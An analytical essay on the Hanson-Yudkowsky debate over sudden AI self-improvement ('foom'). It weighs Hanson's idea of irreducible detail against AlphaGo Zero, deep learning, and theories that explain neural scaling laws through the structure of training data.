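*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts the two exchanged in late 2008, along with some later pieces. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local jump in capability, in which one AI system improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more intelligent than anything else. The number of insights that intelligence requires matters here because a small team might find a handful and keep them secret, but could not produce thousands.

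Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. His team developed the mouse, hypertext and a working publishing system, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. If a few insights were enough for a small group to pull ahead of the world, Engelbart's group should have done so, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

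In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how the city was organised, yet nobody deeply understood why it worked so well. Hanson thought it absurd to expect a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to design one that would make all the others obsolete. He thought that minds, like cities, work because many details are right, and improve gradually because their parts depend on one another.

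Yudkowsky considered Engelbart a poor comparison because Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged. He thought people underestimate the machinery they think with because they notice only what they know. To show what different machinery can do, he compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, and building one doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more. He took this as evidence that modest changes in the design of a mind can have huge effects.

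Hanson replied that the difference was a one-time gain, which came from humans becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he added that research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence his view.

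The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports part of each position. A fairly small change may have made humans much better at learning from one another, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But most of what a modern engineer can do comes from knowledge that earlier generations collected, and a human raised without that knowledge could not build a bridge.

### What irreducible detail means

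Hanson gave the most general version of his case in a short 2014 essay, *Irreducible Detail*. Our best theories rarely give exact predictions, so scientists add a noise term for whatever they can't yet predict. Hanson argues that some of our best theories imply this noise will never disappear, even as scientists keep finding better theories, and he gives five examples.

| Field | What general theory can predict | Why the details stay out of reach |
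|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | Gross features of a physical system | Learning its precise state has a very high physical cost |
| Finance | The overall distribution of returns | Predicting particular returns would be so profitable that few people can often do it |
| Cryptography | Some ways of finding weaknesses | Codes are many and varied, so breaking one takes specific knowledge |
| Innovation | How economies change and grow | Foreseeing particular inventions cheaply would be very profitable, so no simple theory can allow it |
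| Ecosystems | Broad links between species and environments | Each species is adapted to details of the others |

He then adds intelligence to the list, arguing that human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, each useful for a range of tasks but not for everything, and combine many of them in each task. The modules would not work in every possible universe, but they often do in ours. Ordinary software gets its power in the same way. The architecture that organises the modules usually makes only a small difference compared with having more and better modules. If most of the value lies in many expensive parts, there may be no powerful general theory that would transform AI and give its discoverer an overwhelming lead.

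This argument combines three claims that people often run together:

- The world contains detail that no short theory predicts.
- A capable mind therefore needs many specific tools.
- Progress in AI therefore comes from many small innovations.

It is possible to accept that the world is full of detail without accepting either of the conclusions that Hanson draws from it.

### Is the world full of detail that a mind must learn?

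Hanson's examples are good evidence that short theories leave a great deal unpredicted. They are weaker evidence that a mind has to learn all of that detail, because they describe several kinds of unpredictability. A commenter on the essay distinguished systems with a fixed limit on prediction from systems that adapt to whatever people learn about them. Financial markets adapt because traders who find a pattern remove it by exploiting it. The limit on predicting markets therefore depends on how good the other traders are, and it would not stop a trader who was much better than the rest.

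Detail can also be unpredictable without being worth knowing. The exact position of every molecule in a room is irreducible detail, but a heating engineer needs only the temperature and pressure. The output of a good cipher looks random without the key, so studying more of it doesn't help. Neither example supports the idea that minds become capable by taking in detail.

Ecosystems are a much better example. A farmer can't work out from general rules which insects eat which crops in a particular valley, but can learn this by observation and put it to use. The claim that the world's detail sets the pace of AI progress is true only if there is a lot of this kind of detail. Hanson gives plausible reasons to expect that there is, but doesn't measure how much.

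### Does a capable mind need many specific tools?

The world's detail does not by itself show that a mind needs many tools, because facts and tools differ. A telephone directory has no short description, so somebody has to record each number, but a very simple program can store the numbers and look them up. A mind might likewise combine an enormous memory with a few general ways of using it.

A capable agent can also avoid needing to know some details. The writer Gwern Branwen discusses several ways to do this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argues that many problems become harder much faster than they grow in size, so even a very intelligent AI would gain little. For example, if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as its makers can design a mind only √2 times as capable as they were,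 or about 70 per cent as capable as itself.

Branwen replies that theorems about difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while practical agents can accept approximations. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, which becomes extremely hard in the worst case as cities are added. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

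An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. The same is true in cryptography, Hanson's own example. According to Branwen, leaked US National Security Agency documents describe intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys, none of which requires a mathematical breakthrough. The difficulty of breaking the code was often among the least important obstacles.

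This weakens any argument that irreducible detail puts a hard limit on what a mind can achieve, but it does less to weaken Hanson's picture of how minds work. Branwen recommends giving up generality, tuning methods to the data they will be used on, and exploiting the weaknesses of particular systems. An agent that does all this has many tools, each only partly general, so code breaking as Branwen describes it is close to what Hanson had in mind.

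Some argue that human intelligence is general in a stronger sense. Yudkowsky, for example, has pointed out that people design cars even though evolution gave them no part of the brain for it. But Hanson doesn't claim that there is one module for each occupation. One reader of their exchanges compared his view to a toolbox, whose owner can build a wardrobe without a special tool for wardrobes by using several tools on different parts of the job.

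The essay *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that humans can model the thinking of any animal, and that without true generality we would find processes all over the world that were fundamentally beyond our understanding. But we might not recognise such processes, because a mind without the tools to see a pattern would probably treat it as noise, and every field has plenty of noise.

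Some people do better than others at almost every mental task, but this also doesn't settle whether intelligence is a few general principles or a mass of detail. In his 2014 reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that if most tasks draw on many modules, scores on different tasks will be correlated even when the quality of each module varies independently. Suppose a mind has 100 equally important modules and each task uses 50 of them at random. Two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. Similarly, a single capability index can summarise AI systems' scores on many benchmarks well even if no single ability underlies them.

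Hanson's claim that capable minds contain many specific tools is therefore plausible, but the evidence from human performance also fits a more general mechanism.

### Do many tools require many small innovations?

In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A system that does well across that range probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better system needs much better versions of them. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging it. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thinks it makes no more sense to expect one project to invent superintelligence.

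This conclusion follows if people have to build each module, but not if one general learning method can acquire the modules from data. A developer then needs to invent the method only once, and training finds the modules. Hanson's economic reason for slow progress is that most ways of improving a module cost more than they earn, but this no longer applies if one improvement to the method can improve thousands of modules at once.

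The comparison with cities has the same weakness. Hanson is right that a complicated system with interdependent parts is best improved gradually, and neural networks are trained this way, through an enormous number of small adjustments, each guided by the remaining errors. But training shows the result of each adjustment almost at once, while a city planner may wait years to see whether a change worked, so a gradual process can still finish in months.

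Even a system that learns will probably need more examples and a larger memory if there are more particulars to learn, so the detail of the world could still determine how much data and compute a given capability takes. This is a reason why progress might require a lot of both, but it doesn't support Hanson's claim that progress depends on thousands of human discoveries.

The historical evidence on the size of innovations is mixed. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in large chunks. He says the biggest jumps in a long record of the best locomotives were a small fraction of the total improvement. He also points to academic citations, where the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total and the distribution looks much the same in every field. But citations are a doubtful measure of whether AI is lumpier than other fields, because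 the similar distributions may reflect how academics cite one another.

Evidence from AI is mixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the average record made training only about 4.6 per cent faster, which is close to the accumulation of small improvements that Hanson describes. But a single change, from LSTMs to transformers, seems to account for most of the algorithmic gain in pre-training at 2023 compute budgets. Hanson told AI Impacts that big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, and the transformer is a good candidate. He could answer that the transformer made this difference only with far more compute, which arrived gradually.

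Smooth progress can also be fast. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he expected no sudden jumps and believed researchers were not close. The absence of jumps makes an early surprise less likely if the distance is large and the average speed is known, but it does not determine that speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily and unusually fast since 2024.

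Much of Hanson's wider forecasting depends on this point. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey notes in *AGI Timelines* (2016) that one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book on emulated human brains is that other kinds of general AI will take a long time to develop. A learning method that acquires its own tools most directly threatens that assumption.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

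In October 2017, DeepMind published its results for AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo were first trained on games between human experts, and used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and trained without human games. It was given the rules of Go, played against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days, running on four of Google's specialised chips.

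Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson. The program played better after its developers discarded all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. A single laboratory had done this with a simpler design, without buying components from a market of specialised suppliers. Go programs had also gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being far beyond the best humans in about two years, with no AI improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such fast gains, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

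Hanson answered that he had never denied the power of simple tools on particular problems. Computer scientists have had superhuman ways to sort lists for decades, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions with simple mathematics. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. Software that handles a broad range of problems still combines simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. The question is how complex these broad systems are, and one narrow system, however good, provides little evidence about that.

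In a LessWrong thread on AlphaGo, a commenter discussing an earlier version of the program objected that people could have made Yudkowsky's inference when computers beat the best players at draughts or chess. Search through possible moves then looked like the foundation of intelligence, and chess players used the same brains as everybody else, but chess programs did not lead to general AI.

AlphaGo Zero is a poor test of Hanson's thesis for a more basic reason, which is that Go contains almost no irreducible detail. Its rules fit on a page, and every opening and tactic humans have discovered over the centuries follows from them. A program with the rules can therefore generate as much perfectly accurate experience as its compute allows. It could never work out a particular drug's side effects or a particular city's layout this way, because those facts don't follow from any rules it has. AlphaGo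 Zero is strong evidence that human knowledge is unnecessary when a simulator can supply everything there is to know, but its success is very weak evidence about other cases. Even in the computer game StarCraft II, which has hidden information and far more varied situations, DeepMind's program began by learning from human games.

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of objection. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, and suggested that Hanson's supporters might now say the real world holds many facts that are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He wanted them to state this assumption openly so that everyone could watch for evidence against it. His demand is fair, and the assumption is the part of Hanson's position that matters most for the detail account.

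One reader of Hanson and Yudkowsky suggested that the evidence would favour Yudkowsky if neuroscientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Hanson called that a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence.

### Deep learning and the two positions

Language models soon showed a long run of improvement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of its discussion of AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These were simple, standard transformers with a lot of compute, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for the tasks.

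Whether these models became more capable "without becoming more complex" depends on whether we mean the design or the finished system. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, and a programmer could describe either one briefly, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But GPT-3 had 175 billion learned parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, which favours Hanson's. Parameters are only a rough measure of learned detail, since a network may store the same thing in several places or waste some of its capacity.

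The debate of 2008 also contained more specific expectations, and several people have since gone back to judge them.

| Question | Hanson's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc's hand-entered facts lead to capable AI? | Promising, though other designs might do better | No, the facts were words without understanding | Language models surpassed Cyc without using it |
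| Would AI need the knowledge humans had accumulated? | Yes, a great deal of it | A better design could skip much of it | Leading models learn from a large share of all written text |
| How much would compute matter? | A great deal | Much less than algorithms; a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | The compute of leading training runs grew about 5-fold a year |
| Would different AI projects share improvements? | Yes, as designs converged | Hardly, because designs would differ too much | Most developers adopted the transformer |
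| How many insights were missing? | Many small ones | Perhaps about ten | Still disputed |

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. Hanson correctly thought that an AI needs to know a vast amount, but he mistakenly expected that people would have to type it in. He did better than Yudkowsky on compute, the importance of human knowledge and the convergence of designs.

Some critics think this count misses the most important point, that Hanson's view gave little reason to expect one network to write code, translate and answer medical questions. If intelligence required custom engineering for each skill, deep learning should have failed. Yudkowsky has claimed for this reason that events turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. But in the 2008 debate he predicted that human-level AI would be able to learn many jobs, which is different from predicting that a simple network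 trained on text would become so versatile.

Another objection is that Hanson's prediction about sharing holds better for methods than for learned content. Developers copy one another's designs, but they mostly train each new generation of models from scratch and reuse little of what the old ones learned. Researchers can combine some networks by averaging their parameters, but usually only if the networks began from the same partly trained model. The most common way to pass on knowledge is distillation, which uses only a model's outputs.

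The role of compute is also disputed. One critic thought that sending the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008 would have helped more than sending back modern chips. The chips would have been of limited use without the transformer, but the transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute, so it would have looked much less impressive on 2008 hardware.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a large number of small improvements. Critics reply that the first system to reach a new level often contains tricks that later turn out to be unnecessary, so researchers can eventually reproduce it with a much simpler design. Both descriptions could be accurate, since developers may try more tricks than the result requires.

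The main surprise of deep learning was that a fairly simple method could learn an enormous amount of detail. Yudkowsky had expected the method to matter more than the detail, and Hanson had expected that nobody would find a method that could learn so much of the detail by itself. Several commentators have concluded that deep learning contradicted both in different ways, which seems fairer than declaring either one the winner.

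Hanson's position remains strongest where nobody has written the detail down. Pre-training worked as well as it did partly because people had already recorded so much of what they knew and put it online, sparing developers centuries of work. Where there are no such records, laboratories now pay experts for worked examples and build practice environments one application at a time. A general method can learn from these, but somebody has to make them first, and that work looks a lot like the slow accumulation Hanson described.

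## Can the detail of the world explain scaling laws?

As language models grow, their loss falls slowly but very regularly. Several theories trace this pattern to the structure of the data. If a model has to learn a vast number of separate things, most of which rarely come up, each further improvement takes more learning than the last. These theories resemble Hanson's account of minds, but they include equations that researchers can test.

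### Learning the common pieces first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose the version closest to Hanson's picture. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They also assume that a well-trained model learns the most useful pieces first, and that how often each piece is needed for a prediction follows a power law.

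If the pieces are numbered from the most to the least common, the probability that a prediction needs piece k is

p(k) = k^−(1+a) / Z

Here a is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller a is, the more of the total lies in rare pieces. Suppose that each prediction needs only one piece, and that lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. A model that knows the first n pieces then does badly only when it needs a later one, so its reducible loss is proportional to the total probability of the later pieces:

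p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ n^−a / (a × Z)

Reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^−a. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and loss falls as N^−a.

For data, suppose a model must see a piece in use some fixed number of times, τ, before it learns it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(k) uses of piece k, so the rarest piece the model can learn is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)), and substituting this into n^−a gives

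reducible loss ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

More data helps more slowly than more pieces do, because most of the extra examples repeat common pieces that the model already knows.

With a = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as many pieces. The exponent for data is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11, so the same reduction takes 2¹¹ (about 2,000) times as much data.

| Pieces learned | Share of predictions covered | Data needed, relative to the first piece |
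|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1× |
| 1,000 | 53% | 2,000× |
| 1 million | 76% | 4 million× |
| 1 billion | 88% | 8 billion× |

The model learns each piece in a single jump, but each jump is such a small part of the total that the average loss falls smoothly.

These requirements depend heavily on a. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, close to the example's value, but they fitted the total loss without subtracting an irreducible part. The corrected Chinchilla formula treats that part separately and has an exponent of 0.35. With that value, halving the reducible loss takes only about 7 times as many pieces and 15 times as much data.

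### A lookup table with the same exponent

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same exponent for data from an even simpler learner. It is a table that stores every item it has seen, together with the right answer. The table is always right about an item it has seen before and always wrong about a new one. After D examples, its expected error is the sum over all items of

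p(k) × (1 − p(k))^D

which is the chance that the next item is k and that k has not appeared yet. When the frequencies follow the power law above, the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

Other frequencies give very different curves. If a limited number of items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/D, which is still much faster than in most experiments with neural networks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a similar contrast for data built from layers of rules. When all the rules are equally common, a classifier's error follows an S-curve instead of a power law.

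Hutter confirmed the formula on artificial data, then applied the table to the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The error followed a power law reasonably well at first, but eventually fell faster because a book has a finite vocabulary. Hutter calls the table totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. He also conjectures that explaining such slow learning requires real-world data of unbounded complexity. His experiments don't test this conjecture, which is close to the claim that the world's detail never runs out.

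### An artificial task with known pieces

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on a task designed to satisfy their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks. In each, a network receives 100 random bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Extra bits identify the subtask, and the frequencies of the subtasks follow the power law with a = 0.4.

Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law can therefore arise from many sudden jumps. The exponents matched the predictions less well. Loss was predicted to fall with the number of training steps to the power of −0.29, but the measured power was about −0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. So even with known subtasks and frequencies, the exponent also depended on how the networks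 learned.

### Looking for pieces in language models

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. They measured the loss of seven models on about 10 million tokens. The losses of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the power law, so they left it out.

For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single piece. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that those predictions draw on several pieces. But we would also see gradual improvement if models did not learn in separate pieces at all, so this result can't tell us which explanation is right. The researchers acknowledge that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

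Later evidence is mixed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. But in the experiments in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so a jump in performance doesn't have to mean that the learning behind it was sudden.

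Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the pieces directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. If the size of a group reflects how often predictions need a piece, the exponent of 0.083 implies that size should be proportional to rank raised to the power of about −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

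This agreement is weak evidence for the model. The corrected Chinchilla formula would imply a power of about −1.35, which is also within the margin of error. Halving the reducible loss takes over 4,000 times as many pieces at −1.083 but only about 18 times as many at −1.24, which is a large practical difference. The method also gave a power of about −1.1 on the team's artificial task, where the true power was −1.4.

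A clearer test compares the two exponents in a scaling law. If loss falls as model size to the power of −a, it should fall as data to the power of −a/(1+a), so the exponent for data should be smaller. Michaud and colleagues looked at published exponents and found them too messy to support or contradict this. They noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to being equal, but Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the Chinchilla fit. With the corrected exponent of 0.35 for model size, the predicted exponent for data is 0.26, while the fitted value is 0.37.

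*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem. It finds that the quantization model can predict the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps (more steps also mean more data when a language model is trained on each text only once). Pythia is an exception, since its loss fell with training steps to the power of −0.04 to −0.06, more slowly than the predicted −0.08.

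The model also treats the pieces as independent, although many skills build on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that researchers can identify the pieces only after training, and that the pieces they identify often don't match skills people can interpret. As another simplification, the model assumes that parameters and data limit learning separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a version in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of pieces. In that version, rereading the same text does not create new rare skills.

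### Detail as resolution

Another family of theories uses a continuous space, called the data manifold, instead of separate pieces. Data are points in this space, and its dimension d is the number of independent ways the data can vary. For example, photographs of one object that differ only in the camera's angle and the brightness of the light would form a two-dimensional space.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that a network divides this space into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. If the regions have width s, covering the space takes about s^−d of them, and the number of regions is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N. A straight-line approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to s². The usual measures of loss grow with the square of that error, so loss is proportional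 to s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d),

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the loss takes four times the parameters in a space of 8 dimensions, where the exponent is 0.5, and nearly 10,000 times the parameters in a space of 53 dimensions, where the exponent is 0.075.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated the dimension of the data from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final layer. This estimate agreed closely with the dimension implied by the exponent. The results for a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, also fitted the theory well.

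The evidence from language was much less convincing. The exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. The theory predicts only that the exponent should be at least 4/d, because data with a simple structure are easier to learn. This result is consistent with that bound, but the bound is too far from the measured exponent to explain it. They also found only about 7 dimensions within a single passage of text, and concluded that one number may not describe the structure of language well.

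*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to the amount of data. With more training examples, any new case is closer to its nearest known example, so the same reasoning gives an exponent of about 4/d for data. The paper's student networks followed this prediction, but it describes the relationship on standard image collections as less clear.

In one of their experiments, merging the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones did not visibly change the exponent. In another, adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. The exponent seems to depend more on the structure of the images than on how the network has to classify them.

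Researchers sometimes also infer the dimension of the data from the scaling exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses a fitted exponent of 0.54 to infer that its chemical data have a low dimension. This inference assumes that the theory is correct, so it can't test the theory.

Slow progress can come from a long list of separate facts, but it can also come from data that vary smoothly in many ways at once. A small scaling exponent therefore shows that the data are hard to learn fully, but not that they consist of separate facts that a model has to learn one by one.

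### Predicting the exponent from text

Until recently, these theories took the exponent for language from experiments and then looked for a cause. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say that their paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, gives the first theory to predict the exponent for modern language models trained on real text. Their formula applies when data are the limit, and it uses two quantities that can be measured in the text. These are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer.

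The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched experiments with GPT-2-style and Llama-style models on two collections, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is much better evidence that the data determine the exponent than an explanation fitted afterwards would be. But the experiments covered only transformers, and the result does little to support the quantization model in particular, because neither quantity in the formula counts separate facts.

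*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from the power law in how often words occur. The derivation relies on explicit assumptions, and its intermediate steps describe how vocabulary and information grow as texts get longer. The paper does not explain why language has this structure.

A rival theory attributes part of the pattern to the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. In the simple model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the source of the loss depends on the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss depends on how often the missing ones occur, much as in the quantization model. With a lot of overlap, it represents nearly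 all the features, and the remaining loss comes from interference between them. This interference should fall in proportion to 1/width, where width is the number of dimensions.

In openly available language models, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. It proposes changing the width or the feature frequencies, then checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. If interference is the cause, scaling laws would be poor evidence about the detail of the world, because a network that already represented all the features would still show much the same exponent for width.

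### What the theories imply for algorithms

If the data determines the exponent, better algorithms should mostly shift the curve without making it steeper. In the quantization model, an algorithm that let a network learn each piece from half as many examples would halve the data needed to reach any given loss, which is a scale-invariant gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that most refinements to the transformer gave scale-invariant gains.

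But their exponents for LSTMs and transformers differed on the same text, so data can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and Kaplan instead cite earlier results in which the two designs had similar exponents. Bahri and colleagues also found that making a network wider raised its exponent for data, up to a point, while depth mattered less.

The theories can accommodate such results by making the detail depend partly on the learner. Sharma and Kaplan expect the best designs to represent the same data in fewer dimensions. Similarly, in the quantization model, an architecture that can discover more general rules could shorten the list of pieces and change the exponent. For example, a network that memorises sums needs a separate piece for each pair of numbers, whereas one that learns to add needs only a single procedure. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model to argue that architectures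 able to express more kinds of computation scale more efficiently.

This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the world fixes the pace. Some detail may look irreducible only because current designs can't learn the rule behind it. The idea also makes the theories harder to refute, since researchers can always attribute a surprising exponent to a different list of pieces or a different dimension. They would have to measure the pieces and the dimension separately for each architecture, which Sharma and Kaplan left to later work.

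### Can better examples beat the power law?

Developers can also change the data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) observed that slow progress means many training examples are redundant, and studied what happens when a developer removes them. They began with a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two categories with a single boundary. When the examples are chosen at random, its error falls as a power law with the number of examples. If the developer correctly ranks the examples by difficulty and keeps only the hardest, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept.

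This works only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the original collection grows, because at any fixed fraction the power law returns. The ranking must also be very accurate. If the boundary used for ranking is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large collection brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. If the original collection is small, it is better to keep the easy examples.

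In experiments on three image collections, pruning also beat the power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, a large and already carefully selected collection, the best methods could discard only about 20 per cent of the images without lowering accuracy, and most methods did worse. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that methods which score examples individually generally fail when they keep 30 per cent or less of the data, which is where they would have to work to beat the power law.

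In the quantization model, even perfect pruning would not remove the power law. A developer who kept exactly τ examples of each piece would need τ × n examples for n pieces, so loss would fall as the number of examples kept, raised to the power −a. With a = 0.1, halving the loss would still take about 1,000 times as many examples, compared with about 2,000 times without pruning. Pruning helps the perceptron more because one rule determines all its answers, so a well-chosen example gives information about every other case, while an example of an isolated fact gives information only about that fact. Measuring how much pruning helps is therefore a possible way to test how much irreducible detail a body of data contains.

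Sorscher and colleagues did not run this test on language models. Developers may not be able to prune ever more strictly, because the supply of web text is limited and larger training runs need more of it. In the experiments on matching web text to benchmarks, the best fraction of text to keep rose with compute, whereas beating the power law would require it to fall.

### Detail in text and detail in action

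Reading the quantization model as support for Hanson's idea of irreducible detail is a natural interpretation, but Michaud and colleagues do not cite Hanson. They compare their model to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a collection of parts that are mindless by themselves. Even if the interpretation is right, the model supports only the idea that a capable system contains a lot of particular knowledge, not Hanson's further claim that progress needs thousands of separate human innovations.

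The model also ranks pieces by how often they help to predict text, which is not the same as how much they matter when somebody acts. Training loss gives the same weight to a wrong guess about a username as to an equally wrong guess about a drug dose. Much of the rare detail in text may be trivia, while a mechanic's knowledge of how a worn part feels may hardly appear in text. We therefore can't infer from the exponent for text how much detail a system must learn to do a job well.

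A developer also doesn't have to teach a model the pieces in order. With a = 0.1, the millionth piece comes up about once in 42 million predictions. If a model needs 100 examples to learn it, a random collection would have to contain about 4 billion predictions, whereas an expert could write the 100 examples. This takes far less data, but somebody has to know which piece is missing.

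## Do gains in training carry over to real work?

A model can predict text well and still lack the particulars that a job requires. In its practical form, the detail account says that the need for local knowledge, feedback and physical trial limits what even a very capable model can achieve. Hanson's general argument is about how minds work inside, which is hard to observe. The practical claim is easier to test because it is about how models perform on real work.

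### Why detail might hold back a capable model

The best-known illustration comes from John Salvatier's essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017). As a teenager, Salvatier helped his father build stairs. Stairs look simple, but the builder has to cut the long boards at the right angle, timber warps as it dries, and a screw that goes in slightly crooked pulls its bracket out of line. Salvatier wanted to calculate the angle of the cut with trigonometry, but his father wanted to trace it on the board, which is more accurate because the calculation assumes a straight board.

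Salvatier finds the same in physics. A drop of water trapped between two other liquids can reach at least 300 °C without boiling, though water normally boils at 100 °C. He concludes that harder projects depend on more details of this kind, and that people often can't tell in advance which ones matter, because a detail they haven't understood looks like noise.

These examples show that detail matters, but not that a machine would struggle to learn it. Salvatier and others have written that timber warps, so a model's web training data probably includes the fact many times. But that data can't include how far a particular board in a particular shop has warped. The practical claim is therefore more convincing for facts that are local or new than for tricks of the trade that people have already published.

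In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee applied a similar idea to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. He thinks computer chess has misled people. A chess program can work out the consequences of a move because the rules are simple and nothing is hidden, so more computation always helps. Most important work depends at least as much on knowledge as on computation. Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knows. To go further, she would have to make discoveries through trial and error, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

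Lee adds that a lot of valuable knowledge already exists but is out of reach, in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. He compares this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning would fail because the knowledge it needs is spread in small pieces across the economy. Lee expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from rocket companies, since knowing about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. But a single model can learn both subjects, so this follows only if the rocket companies keep their knowledge to themselves.

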